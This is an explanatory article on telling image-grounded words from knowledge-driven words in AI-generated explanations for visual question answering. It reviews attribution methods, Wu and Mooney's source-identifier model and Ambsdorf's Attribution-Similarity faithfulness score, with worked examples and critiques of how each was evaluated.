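# Telling input-based words from knowledge-based words in AI-generated explanations

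## What it means for an explanation word to rest on the input

Many AI models can give a reason along with an answer. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text and produces text, may name the sport in a photograph and then add a sentence about why. Researchers call this sentence a natural language explanation, and people without machine learning training can read it more easily than a heat map or a list of weights. But the model generates the explanation too, and its words have different origins. Some name things in the photograph, while others appear because grammar requires them or because similar sentences in the training data contained them. Attribution methods, which trace an output back to parts of the input, give every word a score, whatever its origin. A word can therefore appear to rest on the photograph when it does not, which distorts any check of whether the explanation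 reflects how the model reached its answer.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman on a tennis court, holding a racket and standing close to the net. A yellow ball lies at the edge of the frame, and an empty umpire's chair stands beside the court. Someone asks a model, "What sport is this?" The model answers "tennis" and explains: "The woman is holding a racket near a net, and players hit the ball over the net in tennis."

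"The", "is", "a", "and", "over" and "in" are function words, which serve grammar and carry little content. "Woman", "holding", "racket" and the first "net" name things that anyone can see in the photograph. The clause about players hitting the ball over the net states a rule of the game, which no single photograph shows, so the model must have learned it in training. Other words are harder to sort. "Near" is a preposition, but it describes where the woman stands. "Net" refers once to the object in the picture and once to nets in general. Because a word's grammatical class is only a first guess at its origin, researchers use two other labels. An evidence-grounded token is one the model produced because of something in the input. A knowledge-driven token came mainly from grammar, habits of wording or facts stored in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

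### One token at a time

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model generates. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a thesis on explanations in vision-language tasks, describes how a model generates an explanation one token at a time. The model processes its input together with every explanation token it has generated so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one of them, for instance the most probable. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, until the text reaches a set length or the model generates an end marker. "Racket" in the tennis explanation thus comes from a distribution that depends on the photograph, the question, the answer "tennis" and the words "The woman is holding a".

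This loop is why "the" receives an attribution. An attribution method divides one output number, or a change in it, among the parts of the input. The calculation is the same whether that number is the probability of "racket" or of an article like "the". Because gradients cannot pass through the step that picks a token, Ambsdorf computes a separate set of attributions for every generated token. His faithfulness score then adds them up over all the words.

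### Three ways to compute an attribution

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline that represents the absence of input, such as a black image, and moves in small steps along a straight line to the real input. At each step, it measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel. For each pixel, it then averages these responses and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values, so that the attributions add up to the change in output between baseline and input.

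*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heat map of an image for a chosen output, which can be any word of a caption. It works on feature maps, the grids in which a convolutional network records where certain patterns occur in the image. It weights each map by the average gradient of the chosen output with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values.

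Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed them as a common measure of feature importance under the name SHAP. For a generated token, the Shapley value of one part of the input is the average change in the token's probability when that part is added to each possible subset of the other parts. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note that the value can be positive, negative or zero, and that the values of all the parts, plus the model's output on an empty input, add up to the model's prediction.

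These methods can divide credit for the same change differently. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the input goes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, while the Shapley calculation credits half to each, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method builds in assumptions, for example about what counts as a missing feature.

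Zero attributions do not reliably show which words do not depend on the photograph. Integrated Gradients assigns zero to any pixel that has no mathematical effect on the output, but in a large network almost any pixel can slightly shift the probability of almost any token. It also assigns zero to every pixel that equals its baseline value, such as a black pixel measured against a black image, even if the output depends on that pixel. The sum of the attributions is not a reliable test either, because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If the probability of "the" is 0.60 with the photograph and 0.58 with a black image, the attributions must sum to 0.02, but individual regions could still receive 0.30 and −0.28. Not every attribution to a function word is noise. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a translation system, the German "und" was attributed mostly to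 its English counterpart "and", but a photograph contains no such counterpart.

### Comparing predictions with and without the photograph

A more direct approach skips the division of credit. It scores the same token twice, once with the photograph and once with the photograph removed or damaged, and measures how far the prediction moves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(w) is the probability of token w with the photograph and Q(w) its probability without, then

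KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log [P(w) / Q(w)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: exchanging P and Q generally gives a different number. The invented figures below use natural logarithms and, for simplicity, treat all remaining tokens as a single alternative.

| Token | Prediction with the photograph | Prediction without it | KL divergence |
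|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | the 0.60, a 0.30, others 0.10 | the 0.58, a 0.31, others 0.11 | 0.001 |
| "woman" | woman 0.80, man 0.05, others 0.15 | woman 0.20, man 0.40, others 0.40 | 0.86 |
| "racket" | racket 0.90, ball 0.04, others 0.06 | racket 0.80, ball 0.08, others 0.12 | 0.04 |

The comparison gives the expected results for "The" and "woman", but not for "racket", although the racket is the most informative object in the picture. The text already contains the answer "tennis", and a model that has just written "tennis" and "is holding a" will probably continue with "racket" whatever the photograph shows. The comparison measures only what the photograph adds to everything else the model still has. KL divergence also covers the whole distribution, so it rises even if the photograph only shifts probability among words the model did not choose and leaves the chosen word's probability unchanged.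 Some comparisons therefore use the change in the chosen word's log-probability instead.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether systems that retrieve and cite documents take their answers from those documents or from memory. They replaced a fact in the documents, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the documents, and a model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that this test could decide came from memory. The researchers then checked which of ten methods could identify those claims without the substitution. The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the documents. Its average score was 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring the effect of removing passages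 scored 0.59 to 0.67. Even the best method was too inaccurate to act on. According to Abbas and colleagues, this is because it detects what the model already knew, and a model may know a date but still take it from the document.

### Attribution, dependence and support

Three properties of an explanation word are easily confused. A word has an attribution if some method has assigned it a number, which is true of every word. A word depends on the input if changing or removing the input changes the model's probability of producing that word. The input supports a word if the word describes the input correctly, whether or not the model used the input to produce it.

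Attribution is at best evidence of dependence. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that studies rarely state. Support differs from dependence because one can check it without the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between sources for generated text. A corroborative source agrees with the text, whichever model wrote it, while a contributive source is training data that helped shape a particular model's output.

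*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer stored in its weights and then found a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which happened. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations failed to meet this standard.

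Dependence and support vary independently, which gives four combinations. The examples are words that a model might write about the tennis photograph.

| | True of the photograph | False of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on the photograph** | "Woman": replace her with a man and the word becomes unlikely. | "Umpire": the tall chair triggers the word, but nobody is sitting in it. Paint out the chair and the word disappears. |
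| **Does not depend on it** | "Ball": one lies at the edge of the frame, but the model writes "ball" about tennis with or without it. | "Crowd": the photograph shows no spectators, and the model mentions them out of habit. |

"Umpire" does not fit a simple split between seeing and inventing, because the image itself causes the error. A word can therefore show a large with-and-without difference and still be false. *HalLoc* (2025), a study of false details in the output of vision-language models, gives the example of a model that calls a lemon purple because there is an eggplant in the same picture. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by replacing an object in a photograph with one that rarely appears in such a scene, then asking about absent objects that usually accompany the original. Models were less likely to report these absent objects once the original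 was gone. Accuracy on these questions rose from 75.2% to 85.4% for Kimi-VL-A3B, but by only 0.2 points for LLaVA-onevision-7B. The edits can leave visual flaws, although Xu and colleagues filtered the images by hand.

In an extreme version of the "crowd" cell, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without supplying the images. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images, so wording alone cannot show whether a description depends on an image. Dependence is even harder to establish when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) flags suspect answers by comparing a model's responses with and without the image. It treats the resulting label as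 a proxy because the output does not show whether the model used the image.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation, and the worst outcome may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misstates the model's reasoning. They also argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, since a person who understood the model well enough to assess faithfulness would not need the explanation. They prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no verdict because every explanation simplifies and so departs from the real process somewhere.

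The words of an explanation can depend on the input without the explanation being very faithful to how the model reached its answer. In an example from Ambsdorf's thesis, a model answered "tennis" for a photograph and explained, "They are holding tennis rackets", which human raters found convincing. The heat map for the answer covered the people and their surroundings, particularly the net, while the heat map for the explanation covered only the rackets. Ambsdorf concludes that the explanation cannot be faithful, because it suggests that the rackets determined the answer. For this conclusion, he has to assume that the heat maps are accurate. If they are, "rackets" is both true of the photograph and dependent on it, but the explanation is still misleading about what the answer was based on.

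Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) acknowledges. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the common tests, which edit the input and check whether the answer and explanation still fit together, measure only self-consistency. Two outputs can agree even though different internal pathways produced them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that existing tests suit models' explanations of themselves, because a model generates such an explanation without access to information about how it made its prediction. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations, and for the best performers the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations evidently carry some information about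 how the model decides, but this result does not show which of their words carry it.

Some words in a faithful explanation may well be knowledge-driven. One question in Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a dataset built on film stills, asks what kind of music a man likes. The answer is classic rock, and the man is wearing a Guns N' Roses T-shirt. The image shows the shirt, but the fact that Guns N' Roses is a classic rock band has to come from general knowledge. In the explanation "He is wearing the T-shirt of a classic rock band", the knowledge-driven words "classic rock" link the evidence to the answer. If the model made the same link when it answered, those words belong in a faithful explanation, and a method that discarded them as ungrounded would remove that link. Words that are true of the image, on the other hand, can contribute very little. "Because there is a person on a surfboard" will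 justify the answer "surfing" for nearly any photograph that prompts it.

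## A visual question-answering model that labels the source of each word

A model can be designed to separate the input-based words in its explanations from the knowledge-based ones. *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018) describes such a model for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image. The model answers the question and then generates a one-sentence explanation. For each word of the explanation, a component called the source identifier computes one weight for language and one for the image. Wu and Mooney published the paper in August 2019 at a workshop on interpreting neural networks.

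A forerunner in image captioning, *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), introduced the "visual sentinel", a summary of what a caption generator already holds in memory. A gate divides attention between this summary and the image. The gate learned without word labels, and it gave the image little weight for "of" and "the", but also for "phone", which is easy to predict after "cell".

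Wu and Mooney also wanted the explanation to mention the objects that influenced the answer. They criticised an earlier system, PJ-X, for justifying its answers after the fact, because it had learned to imitate human explanations that may not reflect how it reached those answers.

### From objects to an answer

The model first uses a segmentation network with more than 3,000 categories to outline the objects in the photograph. It keeps the highest-scoring objects, fewer than 80 in total, and represents each as a vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers. In the tennis photograph, the objects might include the woman, the racket, the net, the ball and the umpire's chair.

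A recurrent network, which processes text word by word, turns the question into another vector. An attention mechanism uses the question to give each object a weight, and the model multiplies the object's vector by that weight. For "What sport is this?", the racket's vector might stay large while the chair's shrinks. The model uses these scaled vectors and the question to compute a score for each candidate answer.

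Wu and Mooney trained this part on VQA v2, a large collection of questions about images, and then froze it, so training the explanation part cannot change the answers. For the explanations they used VQA-X, a smaller dataset of 29,459 question-answer pairs, each with a human explanation. The frozen part answered 80.3% of the VQA-X test questions correctly.

### From the answer to each word

The explanation module takes each object vector, already scaled by the question, and multiplies it element by element by a representation of the question and a representation of the answer. This gives one vector uᵢ per object, and ū is their average.

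Two layers of LSTM, a recurrent network with an internal memory, then generate the sentence. Four steps produce each word:

1. The attention LSTM takes the second layer's previous output, the average ū and the preceding text, and computes a state h.
2. An attention mechanism uses h to distribute weights over the objects. These weights add up to 1.
3. The source identifier computes s = σ(f([h, ū])) = (s₀, s₁).
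4. The language LSTM receives s₀h and s₁ū, and its output gives the probability of every possible next word.

In the third step, [h, ū] joins the two vectors end to end, f is a layer of learned weights that reduces them to two numbers, and the sigmoid function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The output s₀ scales the language signal h, and s₁ scales the image signal ū. With s = (0.9, 0.1), the language LSTM receives nearly all of the language signal and little of the image signal. Both weights can also be high, or both low, because the sigmoid is applied to each one separately. In another version of the paper, Wu and Mooney instead use a softmax, which makes the two weights sum to 1.

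"Language" and "image" are only approximate names for these signals. The attention LSTM computes h partly from ū, so the language signal carries information about the photograph. The image signal also contains the question and the answer. If s₁ were 0 for "racket", the photograph could still influence the word through h or through what the language LSTM retains from earlier words. If s₀ were 0, the answer "tennis" could still influence the word through ū. Wu and Mooney also tried applying s₀ to the language LSTM's own state, but this worked less well because the layer then lost content from earlier in the sentence.

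### What the identifier learns from its labels

To train the identifier, Wu and Mooney needed examples of words that should draw on the image and words that should not. They generated these labels automatically with GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For the vector w of a word and the vector c of a category name, it is

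cos(w, c) = (w · c) / (‖w‖ ‖c‖),

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A word counts as visual if its similarity to the category name of at least one detected object is above 0.6. During training, a cross-entropy loss penalises the identifier when its weights depart from these labels.

A word gets the same label whether the model needed the photograph to predict it or could have predicted it from the answer alone, because the labels don't depend on what the model does. The identifier therefore learns which words name detected objects rather than which words the model took from the image. If the segmentation is right, a visual label indicates that the photograph contains an object with roughly that name. The label is therefore closer to a rough check that the photograph supports the word than to a measure of how much the model relied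 on the photograph.

On VQA-X the difference matters because many explanations, like the earlier one about a person on a surfboard, are easy to guess from the answer. In *e-ViL*, a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, Kayser and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on the questions and answers without the images. Its explanations scored 37.8 on a combination of automatic text measures, against 39.1 for a similar system that also received the names of the detected objects. Even so, "surfboard" will count as visual whenever the segmentation network finds a surfboard.

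Other words, such as "near", "smiling" and "red", depend on the photograph but name no object, so they will usually count as non-visual. GloVe also places related words close together, even when they mean different things. If "man" and "woman" are similar enough, "man" will count as visual in a picture that shows only a woman, and the identifier will learn to draw on the image for an incorrect word.

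### One sentence through the rules

After generating an explanation, the model links some of its words to outlined objects and shows each linked word in the same colour as its object. It links only common nouns with an identifier weight s₁ above 0.5. Each of these nouns is linked to the object with the highest attention weight at that word, provided that weight is above 0.2. Wu and Mooney chose this low threshold because the segmentation network can outline the same object more than once, which splits the attention.

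The table applies these rules to the explanation "The woman is holding a racket near a net, and players hit the ball over the net in tennis." The label column shows the sentence as a training example, and the next two columns show it as if the trained model had later generated it for the photograph. All figures are invented.

| Word | Closest detected object (similarity) | Training label | Identifier weight s₁ | Highest attention weight | Link |
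|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | woman (1.00) | visual | 0.92 | 0.55 | to the woman |
| "holding" | racket (0.31) | non-visual | 0.22 | 0.40 | none: not a noun |
| "racket" | racket (1.00) | visual | 0.90 | 0.61 | to the racket |
| "near" | chair (0.28) | non-visual | 0.10 | 0.30 | none: not a noun |
| "net" (first) | net (1.00) | visual | 0.81 | 0.34 | to the net |
| "players" | woman (0.42) | non-visual | 0.38 | 0.25 | none: s₁ too low |
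| "ball" | ball (1.00) | visual | 0.77 | 0.15 | none: attention too low |
| "net" (second) | net (1.00) | visual | 0.74 | 0.28 | to the net |
| "tennis" | racket (0.64) | visual | 0.58 | 0.24 | to the racket |

The links for "woman", "racket" and the first "net" look right. The second "net" is part of the rule of the game, but it gets the same label because the labelling compares single words and ignores the sentence around them. "Tennis" is the answer the model has just given and doesn't name an object, but GloVe's association between tennis and rackets is enough to link it to a region of the photograph. "Near" cannot be linked, whatever its weights, because only common nouns qualify.

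### What the tests of the identifier measured

Wu and Mooney trained the model both with and without the identifier's loss, using all the VQA-X explanations, and compared the generated explanations with human ones. BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, rose from 23.5 to 24.4 with the loss. CIDEr, which gives more weight to words and phrases that are rare in the dataset, rose from 81.2 to 88.8. Three other text measures also improved. The regions the model highlighted were also slightly closer to those that people had marked.

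The ablation shows that the loss helps the model write more like people, but not that the identifier sorts words correctly. The loss could improve the sentences by encouraging the model to name detected objects, even if the weights were a poor guide to individual words. The text measures are also weak evidence of quality. On VQA-X, Kayser and colleagues found rank correlations with human ratings of only 0.37 for BLEU-4 and 0.40 for CIDEr.

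No code was available, so Kayser and colleagues rebuilt the base model from the description, in contact with Wu. They reached a BLEU-4 of 20.8 and a CIDEr of 77.9. They compared these with the original scores of 23.5 and 81.2, which are for the version without the identifier's loss, so their reproduction did not test whether the identifier helps.

A direct test would check the weights against independent information about each word, such as human labels or the change in the word's probability when the photograph is removed. Wu and Mooney report no such test. They also do not report the identifier's accuracy on its automatic labels, so it is unclear how well the identifier learned even the simpler task of recognising the names of detected objects.

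Wu and Mooney counted the links in 1,000 explanations of correct answers and found that the model linked an average of 1.6 words per explanation to an object. They take this as a sign that the explanations are grounded in the detected objects, but the number depends on the two thresholds and does not measure whether the links are right.

Crowdworkers rated explanations of 1,000 correct answers on how well the highlighted regions supported the answer and how well those regions fitted the linked words. On both questions, about 70% of the ratings were positive and about 45% were strongly positive. These ratings measure support and plausibility. A worker can see whether the word "racket" is linked to a racket in the image, but can't tell whether the model would have written "racket" without that part of the image.

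When Kayser and colleagues had people rate the sentences without highlighted regions, the rebuilt model scored 63.2 out of 100 on VQA-X, slightly below PJ-X at 65.4. The system that received only the names of the detected objects scored 67.1. Evidently a system can produce convincing explanations even when it receives very little information from the image.

### Filtering the human explanations

The people who wrote the VQA-X explanations gave their own reasons and could not know which objects a model would later use. Training on all of them could therefore teach the model to cite evidence that had played no part in its answer. Wu and Mooney tried to remove the explanations that did not match. For an explanation y, they define a faithfulness score

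S_f(y) = cos( g(a, V), g(log p(y), V) ),

where V stands for the object vectors after the question has scaled them, a is the model's score for its predicted answer, and p(y) is the probability it gives to the explanation. The function g is Grad-CAM, which here returns one number per object instead of a heat map. The score is high when the objects that contributed most to the answer also contributed most to the explanation. In one example, the answer about a surfing photograph relied mainly on the surfer. The filter kept a human explanation whose Grad-CAM values also centred on the surfer, and dropped another that centred on the waves.

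Wu and Mooney dropped explanations that scored below a threshold and explanations for questions the model had answered wrongly. About 15,000 remained. In the last round of training, about 30% of the human explanations could not be traced to objects similar to those the model's answer was based on. Wu and Mooney suggest that the explanation may cite different evidence, or that the explanation module may not have learned to connect its words to the right objects. In the second case, the filter removes a good explanation because of a fault in the model.

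The threshold is hard to reconstruct from its printed formula, 0.3 × max(0.02 × it, 1), where "it" is the number of iterations. If iterations are single training steps, the threshold passes 1 after about 167 of them and rejects every explanation, since no cosine exceeds 1. If they are full passes through the data, the threshold stays at 0.3 for all 25 passes and the extra term has no effect. Wu and Mooney say the term helps the untrained module get started. The formula probably contains a misprint, because a minimum instead of a maximum would serve that purpose by raising the threshold gradually from 0 to 0.3. Ambsdorf was also unsure what the term achieves, and Kayser and colleagues found the filter difficult to reproduce from its description.

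Besides filtering the data, Wu and Mooney added a second loss, 1 − S_f, which trains the explanation module to rely on the same objects as the answer.

### Two measures of faithfulness

Wu and Mooney used S_f again to evaluate the finished model, this time on the explanations it had generated itself. They also used a measure based on LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by disturbing its input. LIME blanks out each object with a probability of 0.4, repeats this 256 times, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the answer. The linear model may use only K objects, and the weight wᵢ that it gives to an object estimates that object's influence. If L is the set of objects linked to words in the explanation, the score is

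score = Σᵢ |wᵢ| · maxⱼ∈L cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

Each influential object's score is thus its similarity to the closest linked object. Suppose LIME gives the racket a weight of 0.6 and the net 0.3, and the explanation links only to the woman and the racket. The racket scores 1 because it is linked. If the net's closest match has a similarity of 0.4, the explanation's score is the weighted average, (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.80.

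| Training explanations | LIME-based, K = 1 | LIME-based, K = 2 | LIME-based, K = 3 | Grad-CAM score S_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 chosen at random | 0.588 | 0.601 | 0.574 | 0.38 |
| 15,000 left by the filter | 0.636 | 0.651 | 0.643 | 0.45 |
| 15,000 left by the filter, plus the added loss | 0.686 | 0.705 | 0.678 | 0.56 |

The rise in S_f from 0.38 to 0.56 is weak evidence of greater faithfulness. The filter selects training examples by S_f and the added loss optimises it directly, so successful training would raise it. The increase shows that the alignment carries over to explanations outside the training data, but it does not show whether aligned Grad-CAM values mean that the answer and the explanation share a reason.

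The LIME-based scores also rise, and they are more useful because neither the filter nor the loss optimises them. However, an extra link can never lower the score, even if it leads to an object that had no influence on the answer. Wu and Mooney do not report whether the number of links changed with the training method, so part of the gain could come from linking more objects. They also give no score for randomly chosen objects, which would show how much of the 0.7 comes from general similarity between the vectors.

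Filtering and the added loss also brought the generated text closer to human explanations. With 15,000 training explanations, BLEU-4 rose from 24.1 when the explanations were selected at random to 24.7 with the filter and 25.1 with both the filter and the added loss. Wu and Mooney suggest that the model may have overfitted less, memorising less of its training data. Kayser and colleagues tried the added loss and saw no improvement in performance.

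Results for Self-Critical Reasoning, a related method by Wu and Mooney, are a reason for caution about such gains. The method trains a VQA model to make its correct answers more sensitive to important image regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested it on a dataset where the usual answers differ between training and test questions. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 49.1%. When they trained the model on irrelevant regions instead, accuracy reached 49.2%, and random regions gave almost the same result. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose because the training weakened the model's reliance on the question alone, not because the model used the image better. Their experiments concerned answers, so they do not refute the results for explanations. However, Wu and Mooney's explanation study lacks a similar control.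 It compared filtered explanations with a random selection, but did not test the added loss with the wrong objects.

### Every word counts towards the score

S_f uses the log-probability of the whole sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words:

log p(y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Apart from Grad-CAM's removal of negative values, the sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, including those for "the", "is" and "a", because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In an invented example, the answer "tennis" has the values (0.1, 0.8, 0.6) for the woman, the racket and the net. The vectors for the explanation's content words add up to (0.3, 0.9, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the answer. Adding the function words' total of (0.6, 0.0, 0.1) gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) and lowers the cosine to 0.83, although the stated reason has not changed.

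Words to which the model gives a lower probability tend to have more influence on this total, whether or not they relate to the photograph. If a word has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the word's own score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is 1 − p. At the probabilities used earlier for the tennis sentence, this factor is 0.40 for "The" and 0.10 for "racket".

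Wu and Mooney's source identifier gives every word an image weight. It guides sentence generation and helps select which words to link. Through those links, it also affects the LIME-based score, which covers only linked objects. Wu and Mooney do not use it to correct S_f or to remove any words from that score. Ambsdorf describes his own later faithfulness score as closely related to S_f.

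## A faithfulness score that counts every word, and a proposed cut-off

In his 2022 master's thesis at Universität Hamburg, Ambsdorf adapted Wu and Mooney's idea of comparing the answer's attributions with the explanation's into a score for other models. His version, Attribution-Similarity, covers the question as well as the image. It also includes every word of the explanation, which Ambsdorf considers a weakness because the attributions for function words and knowledge-driven words may add noise. He proposed a cut-off to remove them but did not test it.

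### From token attributions to one score

The score is based on the argument that faithful explanations should have attributions similar to those of the answers they explain. To explain a model's answers correctly across a large dataset, the explanation module has to reproduce, in effect, how the model reaches them. If it relied on different inputs from those used for the answers, it would explain some of them incorrectly.

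The converse does not follow, as Ambsdorf shows with two toy models that each receive a pair of numbers. One returns the second number, and the other returns 1 or −1 depending on whether the second number is zero. The two models calculate different things but have identical attributions. He still conjectures that on complex tasks, consistently similar attributions indicate a faithful explanation.

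Later evidence gives the conjecture some support. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained language models to make choices for fictitious characters, such as which washing machine to buy, and then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute. Some models reported this accurately and others did not. The cosine between the attributions for choosing and for reporting averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so the measure cannot determine whether a particular model reports accurately, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low cosine is only weak evidence of an unfaithful report. They also attributed the outputs to the model's parameters, whereas Ambsdorf attributed them to inputs.

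Attribution-Similarity takes four steps:

1. Integrated Gradients assigns the answer one attribution for each part of the image and each word of the question.
2. The same method runs again for every token of the explanation. The attributions to tokens the model generated earlier are discarded.
3. The attributions of all explanation tokens are added up, which gives one vector for the image and one for the text.
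4. The cosine between answer and explanation, calculated separately for image and text, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the two results are averaged.

If a stands for the answer's attributions and e for the explanation's, the score is

score = ½ · [ (1 + cos(a_text, e_text)) / 2 + (1 + cos(a_image, e_image)) / 2 ].

The cosine ignores the magnitude of both vectors, so a twenty-token explanation can be compared with a one-word answer. Within the sum over tokens, however, a token with large attributions shifts the total more than a token with small ones. A measure that gave every word equal weight would be more affected by function words.

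The rescaling makes the scores easy to misread. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of zero, which means that the two sets of attributions have no overall alignment, not that the explanation is half faithful. A score near 0 means that the attributions are nearly opposite. In one of Ambsdorf's examples, a model answers "no" to a question about protective gear and explains, "he is skateboarding". The image score is 0.03, a cosine of −0.94. The skateboarder and his board slightly lowered the model's score for "no" but raised its score for the explanation. Because the answer and explanation responded to the same regions in opposite directions, the image score is lower than if they had responded to unrelated regions.

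### What happened when the explainer lost some of its inputs

Ambsdorf tested the score on e-UG, which combines two networks. UNITER processes the image and the question and predicts the answer. GPT-2, a language model, then writes the explanation. In *e-ViL*'s human ratings, e-UG's explanations scored highest among the four models compared, mainly because they described the images more accurately.

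GPT-2 receives UNITER's internal features, along with the question and the predicted answer as text. The two texts are redundant, since the features already carry information about both. The texts also let GPT-2 write a plausible explanation without regard to how UNITER reached the answer. Ambsdorf therefore expected faithfulness to rise when he removed the texts and to fall when he removed the features.

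He trained each variant on two datasets, VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE. In e-SNLI-VE, the model receives a picture and a written hypothesis and decides whether the picture confirms the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. He dropped a third dataset because the retrained e-UG reached only half of its published accuracy on it.

| Inputs to GPT-2 | e-SNLI-VE, text | e-SNLI-VE, image | VQA-X, text | VQA-X, image |
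|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, answer and question (original) | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
| Features and answer | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.414 |
| Features and question | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.562 |
| Features only | 0.646 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.546 |
| Answer and question only | 0.450 | – | 0.599 | – |

The text scores on e-SNLI-VE follow the prediction. They rise from 0.52 to 0.65 as the redundant inputs are removed, and the variant without features comes last. As cosines, the scores rise from 0.05 to 0.29, so even the best variant shows only moderate alignment. Ambsdorf concludes, perhaps rightly, that GPT-2 now relies on representations it shares with the answer. But once the separate copy of the hypothesis is gone, the hypothesis can reach the explanation only through UNITER, which is also its route to the answer. This shared route could make the attributions more alike even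 if the explanation still stated the wrong reason.

The results on VQA-X do not follow the expected pattern. The original model has the highest text score, and the variant without features, supposedly the least faithful, comes second. Ambsdorf suspects that the dataset is too small for its 3,129 possible answers and that the models learned its biases.

He also built two other measures from the same explanation attributions. One keeps only the inputs that mattered most for the explanation and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. The other removes those inputs and again records the fall in confidence. For a faithful explanation, the first fall should be small and the second large. Neither measure correlated with Attribution-Similarity (every coefficient was below 0.2), so the three can hardly all be good measures of the same property. For text, the variant without features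 even had the best result on the first measure on both datasets.

### Noise, or different evidence

The image scores on e-SNLI-VE barely differ between the four variants, with all of them between 0.497 and 0.516. The scores of individual examples form a bell curve around 0.5. Ambsdorf offers two explanations, which have very different consequences for the score.

The first is noise. If the image has little influence on most explanation tokens, the method still assigns it small attributions for those tokens, and these may point in arbitrary directions. One e-UG variant explained a contradiction with the sentence "A person cannot be riding a horse and ordering an omelet simultaneously." The hypothesis had mentioned a person ordering an omelette at a diner, so only "riding" and "horse" had to come from the image. The other words repeat the hypothesis or belong to a standard phrasing for contradictions.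 If their image attributions are noise, they could outweigh the attributions for "riding" and "horse".

The second possibility is that UNITER's features contain most of the image and aren't tailored to either task, so the answer and the explanation could be based on different parts of it. In that case, the score is correct and the explanations are not based on the evidence behind the answers.

The bell curve is consistent with the first explanation but does not prove it. If two vectors point in random, independent directions in n dimensions, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If there were 36 image regions, about two thirds of the scores would fall between 0.42 and 0.58. Ambsdorf does not compare the spread of his scores with the spread expected from random directions, which would be a simple check.

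His main evidence for noise is that the image attributions for each e-SNLI-VE explanation add up to a small number, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. But a small total could also come from large positive and negative attributions that cancel, in which case the image would have had a strong influence.

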